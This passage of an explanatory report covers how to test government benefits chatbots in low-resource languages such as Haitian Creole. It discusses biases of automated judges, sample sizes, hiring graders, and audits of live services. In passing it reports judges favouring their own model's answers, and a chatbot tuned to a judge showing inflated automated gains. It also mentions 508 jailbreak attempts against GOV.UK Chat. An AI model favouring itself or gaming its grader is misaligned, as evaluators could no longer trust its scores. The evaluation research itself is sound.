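Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to give higher scores when they are less certain about the text, though this explains only part of the difference between languages. Their test covered no language as poorly resourced as Haitian Creole. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did across ten African languages, and both judges in the institutes' later exercise scored Mandarin more strictly than people did. Because the error can go in either direction, an agency cannot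 simply subtract half a point from every Creole score.

Grading errors distort the measured gap between languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade health answers in English and medical experts to grade them in five other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English and 0.68 in Swahili. A stricter grader in English seems a more likely explanation than better performance in Swahili, and the test had only 30 questions.

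### A model's own style, and English

Judges may also favour answers that resemble their own. Watts and colleagues found that their GPT-based judge was biased towards its own model's answers. Hamna and colleagues tested for this bias by having Sarvam-M grade its own answers. They report in the text that it preferred Qwen3, but in a caption that the automated judges favoured Sarvam-M, so the study is weak evidence either way. An agency can reduce the risk by barring vendors from grading a chatbot with the model that runs it, though this is harder in a language that only a few models can write.

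When an automated judge compares an English answer with one in another language, it may choose by language instead of content. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that some judges almost always picked the English answer and others almost always picked the non-English one.

If an automated judge is weak in Creole, a developer can translate the answers into English before it grades them. *M-GATE* (2026) used this approach to test translation. Its judges read only English text that had been translated into another language and back, and they agreed with people as well for low-resource languages as for others. This shows that the judges could grade English, but back-translation can hide mistakes, so it doesn't show that the text in the other language was right.

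### Dialect, register and connotation

An automated judge can understand a sentence's literal meaning but miss its tone. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Swahili answers about age. The judge and a native speaker agreed on 95% of the answers, but the judge treated "they're still learning" as equivalent to "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness"), which the native speaker found harsher. A benefits chatbot that told a young parent their mistake was childish could pass a factual check and still discourage the parent from asking again.

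In *JuICE*, the best judges caught 19% to 31% of cases where an answer left out essential cultural context. They did better on language mistakes and wrong facts. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each kind of error raised the share it found from 34% to 39%, but also increased false alarms.

Dialects add to the difficulty. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested automated judges on conversations in different dialects of English and concluded that their scores were useful only for comparing models, not for deciding whether the dialect was good enough. The Canadian team in the institutes' first exercise found that the judge ignored regional context in Cantonese. A judge might well fail to detect that a chatbot had answered in the wrong variant of Mixteco.

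### Are people any better?

Human grades are not a perfect standard either. In *M-GATE*, three automated judges agreed with each other more closely than three people did. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.82 for the judges and 0.69 for the people. Some graders in the institutes' first exercise changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. People also tire, and the Somali editor in the discharge-instruction study may have worked too fast. A fluent Creole speaker may not know how Florida counts irregular income, while an automated judge given the right page can compare every answer with the rule.

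Supporters of automated judges can fairly argue that a consistent machine is better than one tired, unqualified volunteer. A vendor's judge may also be the only grader available when an update must be tested the same night.

But consistency is useful only if the verdicts are right. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can be consistent across languages by making the same mistake in all of them. The Indian results suggest that judges also share mistakes, so a second judge may not catch what the first one missed. Fu and Liu found that a majority vote of three judges was usually more consistent than the worst of the three. Voting therefore protects an agency from happening to pick the worst judge, but not from leniency common to all three. People who grade independently are more likely than automated judges to make different mistakes.

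Training can also make people more reliable. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had native speakers grade answers in 47 language varieties. They screened the graders, gave them detailed criteria with examples and collected at least three grades for each answer. Agreement reached 0.84, compared with the 0.54 they list for *PARIKSHA*, though the two studies asked different questions.

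Better instructions also helped the judges, and comparing two answers side by side helped more. GPT-4.1 matched people's preferences 42% of the time when it scored answers separately and 59% when it compared them. One judge with special training reached about the same level of agreement as people. However, when the researchers used a similar judge to improve a chatbot, the gain was 0.6 points larger in automated grading than in human grading. A judge's scores are weak evidence that a product has improved if the vendor trained the product to score well with that judge.

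### Which grading tasks to give a judge

An automated judge can be used alone where a mistake would do little harm and someone will check the result before the public relies on it. In Spanish or Korean, for instance, a developer could use one to compare early versions of a chatbot, find refusals or rule out a clearly inferior product. An agency could also use one to flag suspicious answers for people to read first, as long as people also read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag.

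An automated judge that checks facts needs a written reference and regular checks by native speakers in each language. The judge can compare thousands of answers with the correct deadline and list of documents, and the speakers can measure how often it accepts a wrong answer. With enough of these checks, an agency can adjust the reported failure rate for the judge's errors. The agency should repeat the checks whenever the judge changes, because a different scoring method can change which product ranks first, as happened in EMPATH.

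The evidence does not support using an automated judge alone to approve a chatbot's first release in a low-resource language, or to decide whether its dialect and tone are acceptable. An automated judge also should not make the final decision, in any language, on answers about emergencies or other answers that could seriously harm someone. Claims that a chatbot is as good in Creole as in English also need human grades in both languages, because a lenient judge could hide a gap.

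## Testing a chatbot when few evaluators speak the language

Alaska's court system wrote 91 questions to test a chatbot on probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), staff then cut the list to 16 because running the test and checking the answers took too long. The constraint was staff time rather than the price of computing. Under one setup, 20 queries cost about 11 cents, so all 91 would have cost about 50 cents. The test was apparently only in English. An agency with two part-time graders who read Haitian Creole has to choose even more carefully which answers they read.

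### Choosing what to grade

The agency can first rank questions by how much harm someone could suffer from following a wrong answer. Caseworkers can do this in English before anyone looks for a Creole speaker. Questions about renewal deadlines and emergencies would rank near the top, and questions about opening hours near the bottom.

The next step is to draw a sample. Alaska's 16 questions included some that the chatbot had already got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that staff expected to be common. This is a sensible list to rerun after every update. But staff picked the questions by hand, so the score would not measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, an agency needs a random sample of real or realistic questions.

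With a random sample, graders would spend much of their time on questions about opening hours. The agency can instead stratify, sampling at random within each group of questions but taking more from the groups that matter most. Suppose graders read 150 high-stakes answers and find 15 wrong (10%), then read 50 routine answers and find one wrong (2%). The raw failure rate is 16 out of 200, or 8%. If only 30% of real questions are high-stakes, the overall rate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The agency should also report the 10%, because it describes the answers that can cause someone to lose their benefits.

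### How many answers are enough

A chatbot with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of answering n independent questions without a failure. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a chatbot answers 300 questions without a failure, evaluators can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1%.

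Drug-safety researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they studied. Thoroughness matters in chatbot testing too, because a grader who doesn't know the benefit rules could pass 300 wrong answers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 300 clean answers are split evenly between Creole, Vietnamese and Somali, the limit for each language rises from 1% to 3%.

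Comparing two languages usually takes more grading than people expect. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, explain the standard calculation. The agency first chooses a significance level, the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and the power, the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. The usual choices are 5% and 80%, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.842 in the formula. To tell 90% accuracy in English from 80% in Creole, the number of answers needed in each language is

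n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199

where 0.85 is the average of the two accuracies. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 686 answers per language. With only 100 answers per language, the test would have about a 50% chance of detecting even the 10-point gap, so a report of "no significant difference" would mean very little.

The formula assumes the two languages get unrelated questions. Using matched questions can reduce the number needed, because most will usually have the same result in both languages. If the results differed on only 14% of questions, about 108 matched questions would be enough to detect the 10-point gap. When even that many isn't feasible, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the power of the available sample or pooling resources with other centres.

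### Dividing the work between graders

Few people know both Creole and the benefit rules, so the agency can divide the job. A Creole speaker reads each answer without seeing the official one, writes down in English what it tells the person to do, and notes any unclear wording or wrong dialect. A caseworker then compares that account with the rules. This method has some of the weaknesses of back-translation. The speaker may pick one meaning of an ambiguous sentence without noticing the others, so the agency should ask for every reasonable reading.

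*CLINIC* (2025), a test of health chatbots, divided its checking similarly. Experienced doctors reviewed the medical content after a 30-minute session on the scoring rules and some model examples, while bilingual reviewers checked the translations. A similar joint session would help caseworkers and speakers, because they need to agree on which omissions count as failures.

Some answers need two graders to show how much the grades depend on the grader. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, 18 bilingual people graded 3,000 answers. More than one person graded some of the answers, and a senior reviewer decided the final label. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, at least two experts graded every translation that was checked. Grading everything twice is safer but takes twice as long as grading it once. At five minutes per answer, grading 200 answers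 once and 40 of them a second time takes 20 hours, while grading all 200 twice takes 33.

When two graders disagree about an answer, the agency should keep both original grades even after settling the dispute, since an answer that two fluent speakers understand differently may confuse the public too. If the agency can find only one grader, it can mix some earlier answers in with new ones a few weeks later, without telling the grader. Comparing the old and new grades will show whether the grader is consistent, though not whether the grades are right.

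### Correcting for an automated judge's mistakes

An automated judge can grade the answers that human graders have no time for. But *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) concludes that developers need to validate both the judge and the way they instruct it in each language before using it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a judge built for five languages. Its developers compared it with human ratings only in English, where the check was least needed.

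Calibrating the judge against native speakers' grades gives two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these to correct the judge's raw score with a formula that was first developed for imperfect medical tests. They count answers marked correct, but the same formula works for flagged answers:

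failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of Creole answers and its specificity is 0.97. If the agency uses the sensitivity measured in English, 0.90, the corrected failure rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.87, or 3.4%. If speakers measure the sensitivity in Creole and find that it is only 0.60, the rate is 0.03 ÷ 0.57, or 5.3%. For 1,000 answers, the difference looks like this:

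| Sensitivity | Bad answers | Bad and flagged | Good but flagged | Bad but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, from English | 34 | 31 | 29 | 3 |
| 0.60, from Creole | 53 | 32 | 28 | 21 |

Both corrected rates are below the raw 6% because nearly half the flags are false alarms. The difference in the last column is more serious. An agency relying on the English figure would think the judge had missed about three bad answers, when it had missed about 21.

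The accuracy of the correction depends on the calibration. Suppose the judge flagged 12 of 20 bad answers, giving the sensitivity of 0.60, and passed 97 of 100 good ones, giving the specificity of 0.97. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for small calibration samples, and here it runs from 0% to about 11%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity. If the judge actually flags 6% of good answers instead of 3%, all of its flags could be false alarms.

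The graders could instead have read 120 answers chosen at random. If they found six bad ones, the interval for the failure rate would be about 2% to 10% without the judge. In this example the judge doesn't improve the estimate, although it can still pick out suspicious answers to read first. With more calibration it could do better. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten good and ten bad answers, then using the results to decide which kind to grade more. Bad answers may be hard to find, since a chatbot that fails 5% of the time produces only 20 in 400. The agency can make some by changing a date or dropping a "not", but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, which would make the judge look too sensitive.

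A judge's calibration for one chatbot may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Reusing one model's calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. An agency comparing two vendors therefore needs some human grades for each vendor's answers. If the measure is close to 0 for either vendor, the correction divides by that small number and the result is not worth reporting.

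### A maternal health chatbot in India

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) combined many of these methods in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*. They worked with a health technology company, a non-profit and a hospital. The company runs a WhatsApp service that sends pregnancy advice in English, Hindi and Assamese. Users had already typed 781 questions that the scripted service could not answer, so the researchers could test the new chatbot on real messages, which were often short, vague and in a mixture of languages.

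The chatbot first uses fixed rules to check for explicit signs of danger, such as heavy bleeding or a wish to die. If it finds none, it compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A similarity score of at least 0.50 triggers a fixed message written by experts for emergencies, and a score from 0.30 up to 0.50 triggers one advising same-day care. For other questions, the chatbot searches medical guidelines, and GPT-4 Turbo writes an answer from the results. It can still switch to an emergency message at that point.

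The researchers tested the chatbot's parts separately before testing the whole system. For the search, they used 100 AI-written questions whose answers were spread over several passages. The best version put at least one directly useful passage in its top five results for 83% of questions. They instead chose a version that did so for 74%, because on the real messages it led to answers that an automated judge rated higher, and it more often brought up danger signs.

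To test the danger check, the partners wrote 150 patient profiles and decided the right response to each. The researchers then turned the profiles into questions.

| | Given an urgent message | Treated as ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 90 emergencies | 78 | 12 |
| 60 other questions | 9 | 51 |

The chatbot caught 86.7% of the emergencies and raised false alarms on 15% of the other questions. It caught 43 of the 45 most urgent cases and 35 of the 45 that needed care the same day. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the most urgent ones could be as high as about 15%.

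Lowering the similarity thresholds would catch more emergencies but also send more healthy women to a clinic, making them anxious, taking up their time and money, and adding to the clinic's workload. The partners preferred too many referrals to too few, and settled many of the rules symptom by symptom. The balance also depends on how common emergencies are, and they made up 60% of this test. If only 20 in every 1,000 messages were emergencies, a system with the same rates would catch about 17, miss three and raise 147 false alarms.

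The chatbot gave emergency responses much less often in real use than in the test. It gave only four among 781 real messages, and experts agreed with all of them. The non-emergencies in the test may have been unusually hard to classify, or the chatbot may have been missing real emergencies. The experts who checked its fixed responses could not tell which explanation was right, because they looked only at the 17 messages that had triggered one. An agency running a similar check should also have someone read a random sample of the messages that its filter let through.

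Jha and colleagues report similar results in the three languages, but the figures are hard to interpret. Overall accuracy on the 150 questions works out to 86.0%, while accuracy by language is 89.4%, 90.7% and 86.2%. An overall average can't be lower than every average it combines, so the results by language must come from a different set of questions or a different run.

An automated judge compared four versions of the whole system on the 781 messages. At first it agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time, because it marked down admissions of uncertainty and scored Indian medical guidance as wrong. Agreement improved substantially once the researchers gave it the passages the chatbot had used. An agency could expect the same problem if its judge has information on the federal food assistance rules but not Florida's.

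Three medical professionals then graded 59 written answers. All three read 18 of them, two read 25 and one read 16, for a total of 120 readings instead of the 177 needed if everyone had read every answer. They found serious factual errors in two answers and no serious safety problems. The researchers put the upper limit for the rate of serious safety problems at 6.1%, slightly above the 5.1% given by the rule of three, because they used a stricter interval. The graders agreed moderately on correctness but very little on communication, so paying for more grades on tone would have added little without clearer criteria. The criteria had already gone through three versions because the experts kept noticing problems that the first four categories did not cover.

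### Finding and paying evaluators

Community organisations are often the best place to find speakers, particularly of languages that have no formal certification. In India, Hamna and colleagues found speakers through Karya, an organisation that provides paid digital work. The question writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all regularly used AI chatbots. Many people who struggle with official letters are older and have less schooling, so an agency would need to recruit some of them as well.

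Volunteers can also help, but they may rate too generously. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) plans to test translation into two Namibian languages with about 40 volunteers, and acknowledges that they are mostly supporters of the project. Roughly five to ten people will rate each of the 50 items. This should give a reliable grade for each item, but 50 items are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

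Court and hospital interpreters have usually demonstrated their skill and are used to keeping secrets. Their experience with speech makes them better suited to testing a voice assistant than to judging spelling. They may also see the chatbot as a threat to their jobs. An agency can check whether this affects their grading by mixing in unlabeled answers written by people and seeing whether the interpreter fails those too. Grading also takes time away from patients and defendants, which matters if a county has only one Mixteco interpreter.

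Agencies can share graders. According to Vij and colleagues, Singapore's institute wrote the grading guide and ran the tests in the safety institutes' joint exercise, and each institute graded between one and three languages. The institutes also improved the guide through discussion, for instance by adding a category for answers that fitted neither grade. Most languages still had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Florida, Massachusetts and New York, which all have large Haitian communities, could share a pool of Creole graders, but each state's caseworkers would still have to check the answers against that state's rules.

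Hamna and colleagues paid 10 rupees for each question written and 20 rupees (less than 25 US cents) for each answer graded. Paying per answer rewards speed, so an hourly rate is probably better for careful work. At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, the 20 hours of grading in the earlier example would cost $1,200 per language. Most agencies could afford that for a test before launch, but they may struggle to find people to do the grading.

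Confidentiality is harder to protect in a small community. A grader may recognise a neighbour from a question about a sick child and a job at a particular farm, even with the names removed. The agency can change such details before anyone outside the agency sees the question, and ask graders to sign a confidentiality agreement. Graders need protection too, since neighbours may blame them for a bad chatbot. The Namibian project keeps its raters' identities private.

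With indigenous languages, the agency may need the community's consent as well as each grader's. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, include a people's authority to control data about them. Recordings and corrected answers could later be used to train a commercial product that the community never agreed to. Some peoples have a formal body to ask, such as the Navajo Nation's board for reviewing research on human subjects. Mixteco speakers in California have no single government to approach, and a community organisation can give useful advice but cannot consent for everyone. The agency should explain beforehand who will keep the data and what it may be used for, and be prepared to accept a refusal.

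### When nobody can test the language

Sometimes an agency will find no evaluators who speak the language, or too few to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. It can still offer answers translated in advance, connect people with an interpreter, or choose not to offer the chatbot in that language.

For common questions, answers translated beforehand are the best substitute, provided the agency can find two translators so that one can check the other's work. At the speed of the professional translators in Brewster and colleagues' study, translating 100 short answers would take 28 hours, plus time for checking and updates. A menu of translated questions is safer than software that picks the answer, since nobody could test whether it picks the right one, but a menu doesn't help anyone whose question is not listed. For people who don't read the language, the agency can record the answers as audio.

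Emergency messages also have to be translated. The Indian chatbot's urgent messages existed only in English at the time of the tests, so a woman who described heavy bleeding in Hindi could get an English reply. When the danger check was on, the automated judge gave the chatbot worse scores for matching the user's language, and the researchers decided that the messages needed translating.

An interpreter can handle unusual questions and ask what someone means, but the agency must pay for each conversation. If 40 people a day each need 15 minutes, that is ten hours of interpreting, plus the caseworker's time. Mixteco may require two interpreters, one between Mixteco and Spanish and another between Spanish and English, which slows the call and adds another chance of error. People may also have to wait until the office opens. The chatbot should do as little as possible, such as offering a button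 in each language that shows the telephone number and opening hours.

Leaving the language off costs the agency the least, but people who need help may then ask a child to translate or use a consumer chatbot that the agency has not tested either. The agency must still meet any legal duty to give them meaningful access in some other way. Taking Creole off the menu also will not stop a language model from answering a question typed in Creole, so the agency has to block those answers and show a short translated message explaining where to get help from a person. It can also count the blocked messages in each language, allowing for misidentified languages, to decide which languages to seek graders for next.

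## Audits, pilots and user reports from services in operation

Tests before launch use preselected questions. Once a service is open, an agency can also see who uses it, where they give up and what happens to them afterwards. Outsiders can audit public websites or ask the organisations that help immigrants. So far, this work has mostly covered whether help exists in a given language, and much less often whether the help is correct.

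### Chatbots on food-assistance websites

Each state runs the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-assistance programme, through its own website. Researchers at Rutgers University checked 56 state and territory sites by hand. New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Insights from an Audit of SNAP Websites’ Chatbot Services* (2024) reports that 11 sites had a chatbot and that four of these, in Florida, Kansas, Kentucky and Massachusetts, worked in Spanish.

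Some of the chatbots did equally well in both languages. Others could not distinguish "when" from "how" in Spanish, or picked out the word "SNAP" and replied with links to English pages. One Spanish chatbot did not recognise "SNAP". Some sites hid the chatbot behind a small icon or an obscure link, so low use in Spanish may only mean that people did not find it.

The count of sites with a Spanish chatbot is reliable, because checking for one doesn't require knowing Spanish. The evidence on quality is weaker. According to the Rutgers School of Communication and Information, the researchers sorted their observations into themes, which can identify kinds of failure but not how often they happen. Replies triggered by a single keyword also suggest older software, and a chatbot built on a current language model would probably fail in other ways.

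*Working Toward an Equitable Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2025) describes a prototype that researchers built because New Jersey had no SNAP chatbot. The prototype retrieves text from the state's SNAP website, and an OpenAI model uses it to answer in the language of the question, with vocabulary suitable for a 13- or 14-year-old. Staff can trace each answer to particular wording on the website, but the website is in English, so a Spanish speaker who checks the source may not be able to read it.

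The researchers also interviewed people in New Jersey about which languages a chatbot should offer and when it should pass a user to a human. They evaluated the prototype for accuracy, readability and parity between English and Spanish. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey’s Public Services* (2026), which announces the finished report, recommends dedicated bilingual checking and concludes that the state is ready for a "measured and accountable pilot". The announcement gives no scores for the prototype, so it does not show whether the design closes the gap between the two languages.

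### Machine translation on public websites

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights looked at a wider range of sites. It drew a random sample of 80 counties, stratified by urbanization, share of LEP residents and recent change in foreign-born population. Its staff examined the counties' home pages, the SNAP sites of the 31 states containing them, and the home pages of 153 hospitals. They visited each site once with a pop-up blocker and once without, because a blocker can stop a tool such as Google Translate from opening, and someone using a library computer may not be able to turn it off.

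| Translation offered | State SNAP sites | County sites | Hospital sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 53% | 82% |
| Link to machine translation only | 19% | 44% | 7% |
| Built-in translation only | 13% | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 55% | 4% | 8% |

These figures probably understate how much the sites depend on software, because the Commission could not tell who or what had produced the built-in translations, some of which may also be unedited machine output. Where a SNAP site had only one built-in language, that language was always Spanish. Most of the translation into a county's second and third most common languages came from a linked tool. Only three of the 31 SNAP sites and six of the 80 county sites warned readers that a translation might be inaccurate.

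People also have to find the translation. Georgia's SNAP site has a button labeled "¿Habla Español?", which translates the page into Spanish and opens Google Translate with its full list of languages. A Vietnamese speaker would have to guess that a button in Spanish leads to a Vietnamese translation. Many of the linked tools list languages by their English names, such as "German" instead of "Deutsch". A chatbot with either kind of menu would attract few Vietnamese speakers, however good its Vietnamese was.

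Hospitals rarely translated their pages, but 88% of their sites mentioned language help somewhere, compared with 5% of county sites. The Commission thinks the difference is probably due to Section 1557, the health-care law with the human-review rule. The help can still be hard to reach, as on one Ohio hospital's website, where a notice in 16 languages is three clicks away through pages in English.

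Because the sample was random, the county figures are a reasonable guide to the country, though it included only 12 rural counties. The Commission did not call the telephone numbers listed on the sites or check whether any translation was accurate, so a county could do well in the audit even if its translations made no sense.

### What community organisations said about technology

The 20 organisations that answered the Commission's survey described problems that a website check cannot detect. Refugee Assistance Partners of NJ said its clients could not make hospital appointments because the telephone menus were only in English and Spanish, and they "can't get past the first question". Some organisations were pleased with the translation tablets that hospitals now use, while others complained of errors. Several said older people struggled with any online system. One reported that staff sometimes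 offered a translation app because they didn't know they had to provide an interpreter.

A programme manager in the West reported that staff in health services, schools and county offices treated Farsi, as spoken in Iran, and Dari, as spoken in Afghanistan, as a single language. They sent Dari interpreters for proficiency tests in Iranian Farsi. An agency could easily make the same mistake when hiring graders for a chatbot, and could then approve one that Afghans find hard to follow.

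These replies came from people who help LEP residents, not from the residents. The Commission also found no suitable organisation in or near 26 of its 80 counties, so the survey leaves out places where people may have the least help. The survey is useful for identifying failures to look for, but it cannot show how common they are.

### New Jersey's unemployment glossary

New Jersey's labour department has measured what happened after it improved its Spanish. Digital Government Hub's *AI Translation Assistants for Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2024) reports that workers with limited English are 50% less likely to receive unemployment benefits than those whose main language is English. Language is only part of the reason, because these workers are also more likely to have jobs that complicate an application.

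*How New Jersey is using generative AI to scale their human-centered approach* is an account of the project by U.S. Digital Response, the non-profit that worked on it. The state's approved translation companies did not know the vocabulary of unemployment insurance, so the partners spent eight months writing Spanish text with policy experts and bilingual front-line staff. They then checked the text with 15 Spanish speakers from ten countries. This work produced a Spanish application form, a plain-language glossary and a translation guide.

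The partners then gave these materials and the relevant policies to commercial language models. The partners also wrote a library of instructions for producing clear Spanish and a rubric for grading the results. The glossary helps the model distinguish between terms such as "laid off" and "fired", a difference that can determine whether someone qualifies. According to the State of New Jersey's announcement, *New Jersey & USDR, with support from Google.org, release LLM training materials* (2024), the assistant translates only public information and templates without personal details. It is therefore closer to a tool for preparing stored answers than to a chatbot.

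The largest measured gains came from an application form that people wrote before the AI work. After New Jersey launched the form in April 2024 as part of a wider redesign, the average application took 28 minutes instead of more than three hours, and Spanish speakers finished as quickly as English speakers. Among people who applied in Spanish, 20% more went on to the next step. Government Technology's *New Jersey Offers AI Translation Tools to Other States* reports that the share of applications in Spanish rose from one in 120 to about one in 44, and credits the AI tool. The new form seems a better explanation, since the state had never offered its initial application in Spanish until then.

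The AI step has only preliminary results. U.S. Digital Response says the step tripled translation speed and produced text "90% similar" in overall quality to expert translations. Spanish-speaking workers could barely tell the two apart in readability tests. That is a good sign for style, but a reader without the English text would not notice if the software had written "fired" where the original said "laid off".

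Illinois has already added the Spanish glossary to its own translation tool, so states can share this work. Extending the method to other languages will be harder. Gillian Gutierrez, who leads New Jersey's project, told Government Technology that "there are only so many people who can speak Haitian Creole" in the state's call centres. The state would need those same people to write a Creole glossary as well as answer calls.

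### GOV.UK Chat's rise from 76% to 90%

The British government ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat before its launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the GOV.UK iPhone app. The Government Digital Service reports in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest, and credits both its data scientists and better underlying models.

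Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, counting an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question. This standard is stricter and more useful than checking for false statements. The Government Digital Service does not say how many grades came from people, or whether the two scores came from the same questions, so some of the 14-point rise could be due to an easier test.

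The chatbot also answered only 88% of the questions it should have been able to answer. If the 90% refers to the questions it did answer, about 79% of suitable questions got an accurate reply (0.88 × 0.90). Some people received no answer because of how they phrased a question, so the developers made the chatbot ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. This may particularly help people writing in a second language.

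The Government Digital Service's account gives no results for Welsh or any language other than English, and does not mention testing in those languages. It would be unsafe to assume that the 90% figure applies to Welsh. Volunteers who install test software on an iPhone are also unlikely to include many people who struggle with official English. The developers could search the 26,508 pilot questions for any in other languages and have speakers of those languages grade the replies.

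The safety result has a similar limitation. The Government Digital Service counted 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving a harmful or inappropriate reply, and says that its guardrails stopped all of them. But the count would omit any attempt that both the filter and the people reviewing the records missed. Such misses are more likely in a language that the filter handles poorly and the reviewers don't understand well.

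The figures for user satisfaction are less certain than those for accuracy. In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures appear to come from only 45 responses, so the true share of users who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%. People may also be satisfied with a wrong answer until they act on it.

Users who wanted an adviser with access to their personal details could not reach one through the chatbot, though the developers plan to add that option. Three people posted about their own cases in comments on the Government Digital Service's blog post. One asked how to get a letter about aid for their children, and another, writing in uncertain English, wanted help with a council tax bill.

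### Pilots with people who know the answers

Some developers begin with users who can tell whether an answer is right, because ordinary users often cannot. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India, known as ASHAs. Field workers from a health organisation asked it 374 questions and graded the replies. They marked 273 as accurate and complete, 17 as accurate but incomplete and 9 as inaccurate. The other 75 replies were "I don't know".

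The chatbot was therefore fully right on 73% of all questions and 91% of those it tried to answer. An agency should ask for both figures in each language, since a chatbot could keep the second figure high in Creole by declining to answer most questions.

The pilot also revealed a problem that a test in formal Hindi might have missed. When someone asked about ASHAs, the translation software translated the word as "hope", which is what "asha" means in Hindi, and the chatbot said it didn't know. The developers then gave the model both the Hindi question and its English translation. The Rutgers researchers found that names such as "SNAP" can cause the same problem in Spanish.

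Knowledgeable users can also take part in experiments. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helps caseworkers in Los Angeles with programmes such as SNAP. In a randomised trial, it improved the accuracy of their answers by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. In a separate 14-week pilot in real offices, use tended to decline. Neither study alone would have shown both results. The trial did not compare languages, but an agency could give the chatbot to a random selection of caseworkers who serve Creole speakers and check whether their clients get more accurate advice.

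### America.gov and changes after launch

The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 with Google as a technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, and the website says it turns "29,000 websites into one" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). It is unclear which languages it handles well, and there seems to be no published test of its accuracy in any language.

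Oberoi reports that users can speak to America.gov or upload a PDF. Someone could upload an English benefits letter and ask in Creole what it means. The chatbot's answer would in effect be a translation, which the agency that sent the letter would not see. At launch America.gov only gives information, but the government plans to add applications and renewals from 2027. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that an executive order requires agencies to connect many of their services to America.gov. A weakness in one language could therefore affect several programmes at once.

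America.gov's answers also changed soon after it opened. The chatbot, which President Trump had called "damn good", contradicted some of his more controversial claims and then began declining to answer certain questions, according to an AFP report in CR Hoy's *Chatbot que Trump llamó “condenadamente bueno” lo contradice* (2026). The report appeared two days after the launch, so a first-day test of those questions would already have been out of date by then.

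A change to a chatbot can affect each language differently. If a developer tells a chatbot in English to avoid a topic, it may still discuss that topic in Vietnamese, or start refusing harmless Vietnamese questions about similar topics. An agency can check for this by running a fixed set of questions in every language it offers, both daily and after every known change. Software can flag replies that differ from the previous day's, so speakers of each language need to read only those.

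### What to record in each language

Most services record how many people use them and how satisfied they are. These totals mostly reflect English speakers, so an agency needs the same figures for each language. This invented month shows why it also needs several kinds of figure:

| | English | Spanish | Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 40,000 | 6,000 | 150 |
| Ended after one reply | 30% | 33% | 60% |
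| Passed to staff | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| Complaints | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong answers in a random sample | 12 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 14 of 60 |

To interpret the number of conversations in a language, the agency has to compare it with the number of people who need that language. If 5,000 households on food assistance speak Creole and the chatbot had only 150 Creole conversations in a month, most of those households did not use it that month. They may not have needed it, but the agency should check that they can find it.

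The agency should record the language the user chose, the language the software detected and the language of the reply. A mismatch is a warning sign, and a program can find it in seconds without a bilingual grader. For example, 40 people might choose Creole but get replies in French because the software mistook their messages for French. Counting conversations only by detected language would hide the problem, because the software would list all 40 under French.

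Abandonment is harder to interpret. A person who leaves after one reply may have got the deadline they wanted, or may not have understood the reply. The difference between abandonment rates of 30% in English and 60% in Creole is large enough to investigate, and a Creole speaker could read 20 of the abandoned conversations in an afternoon.

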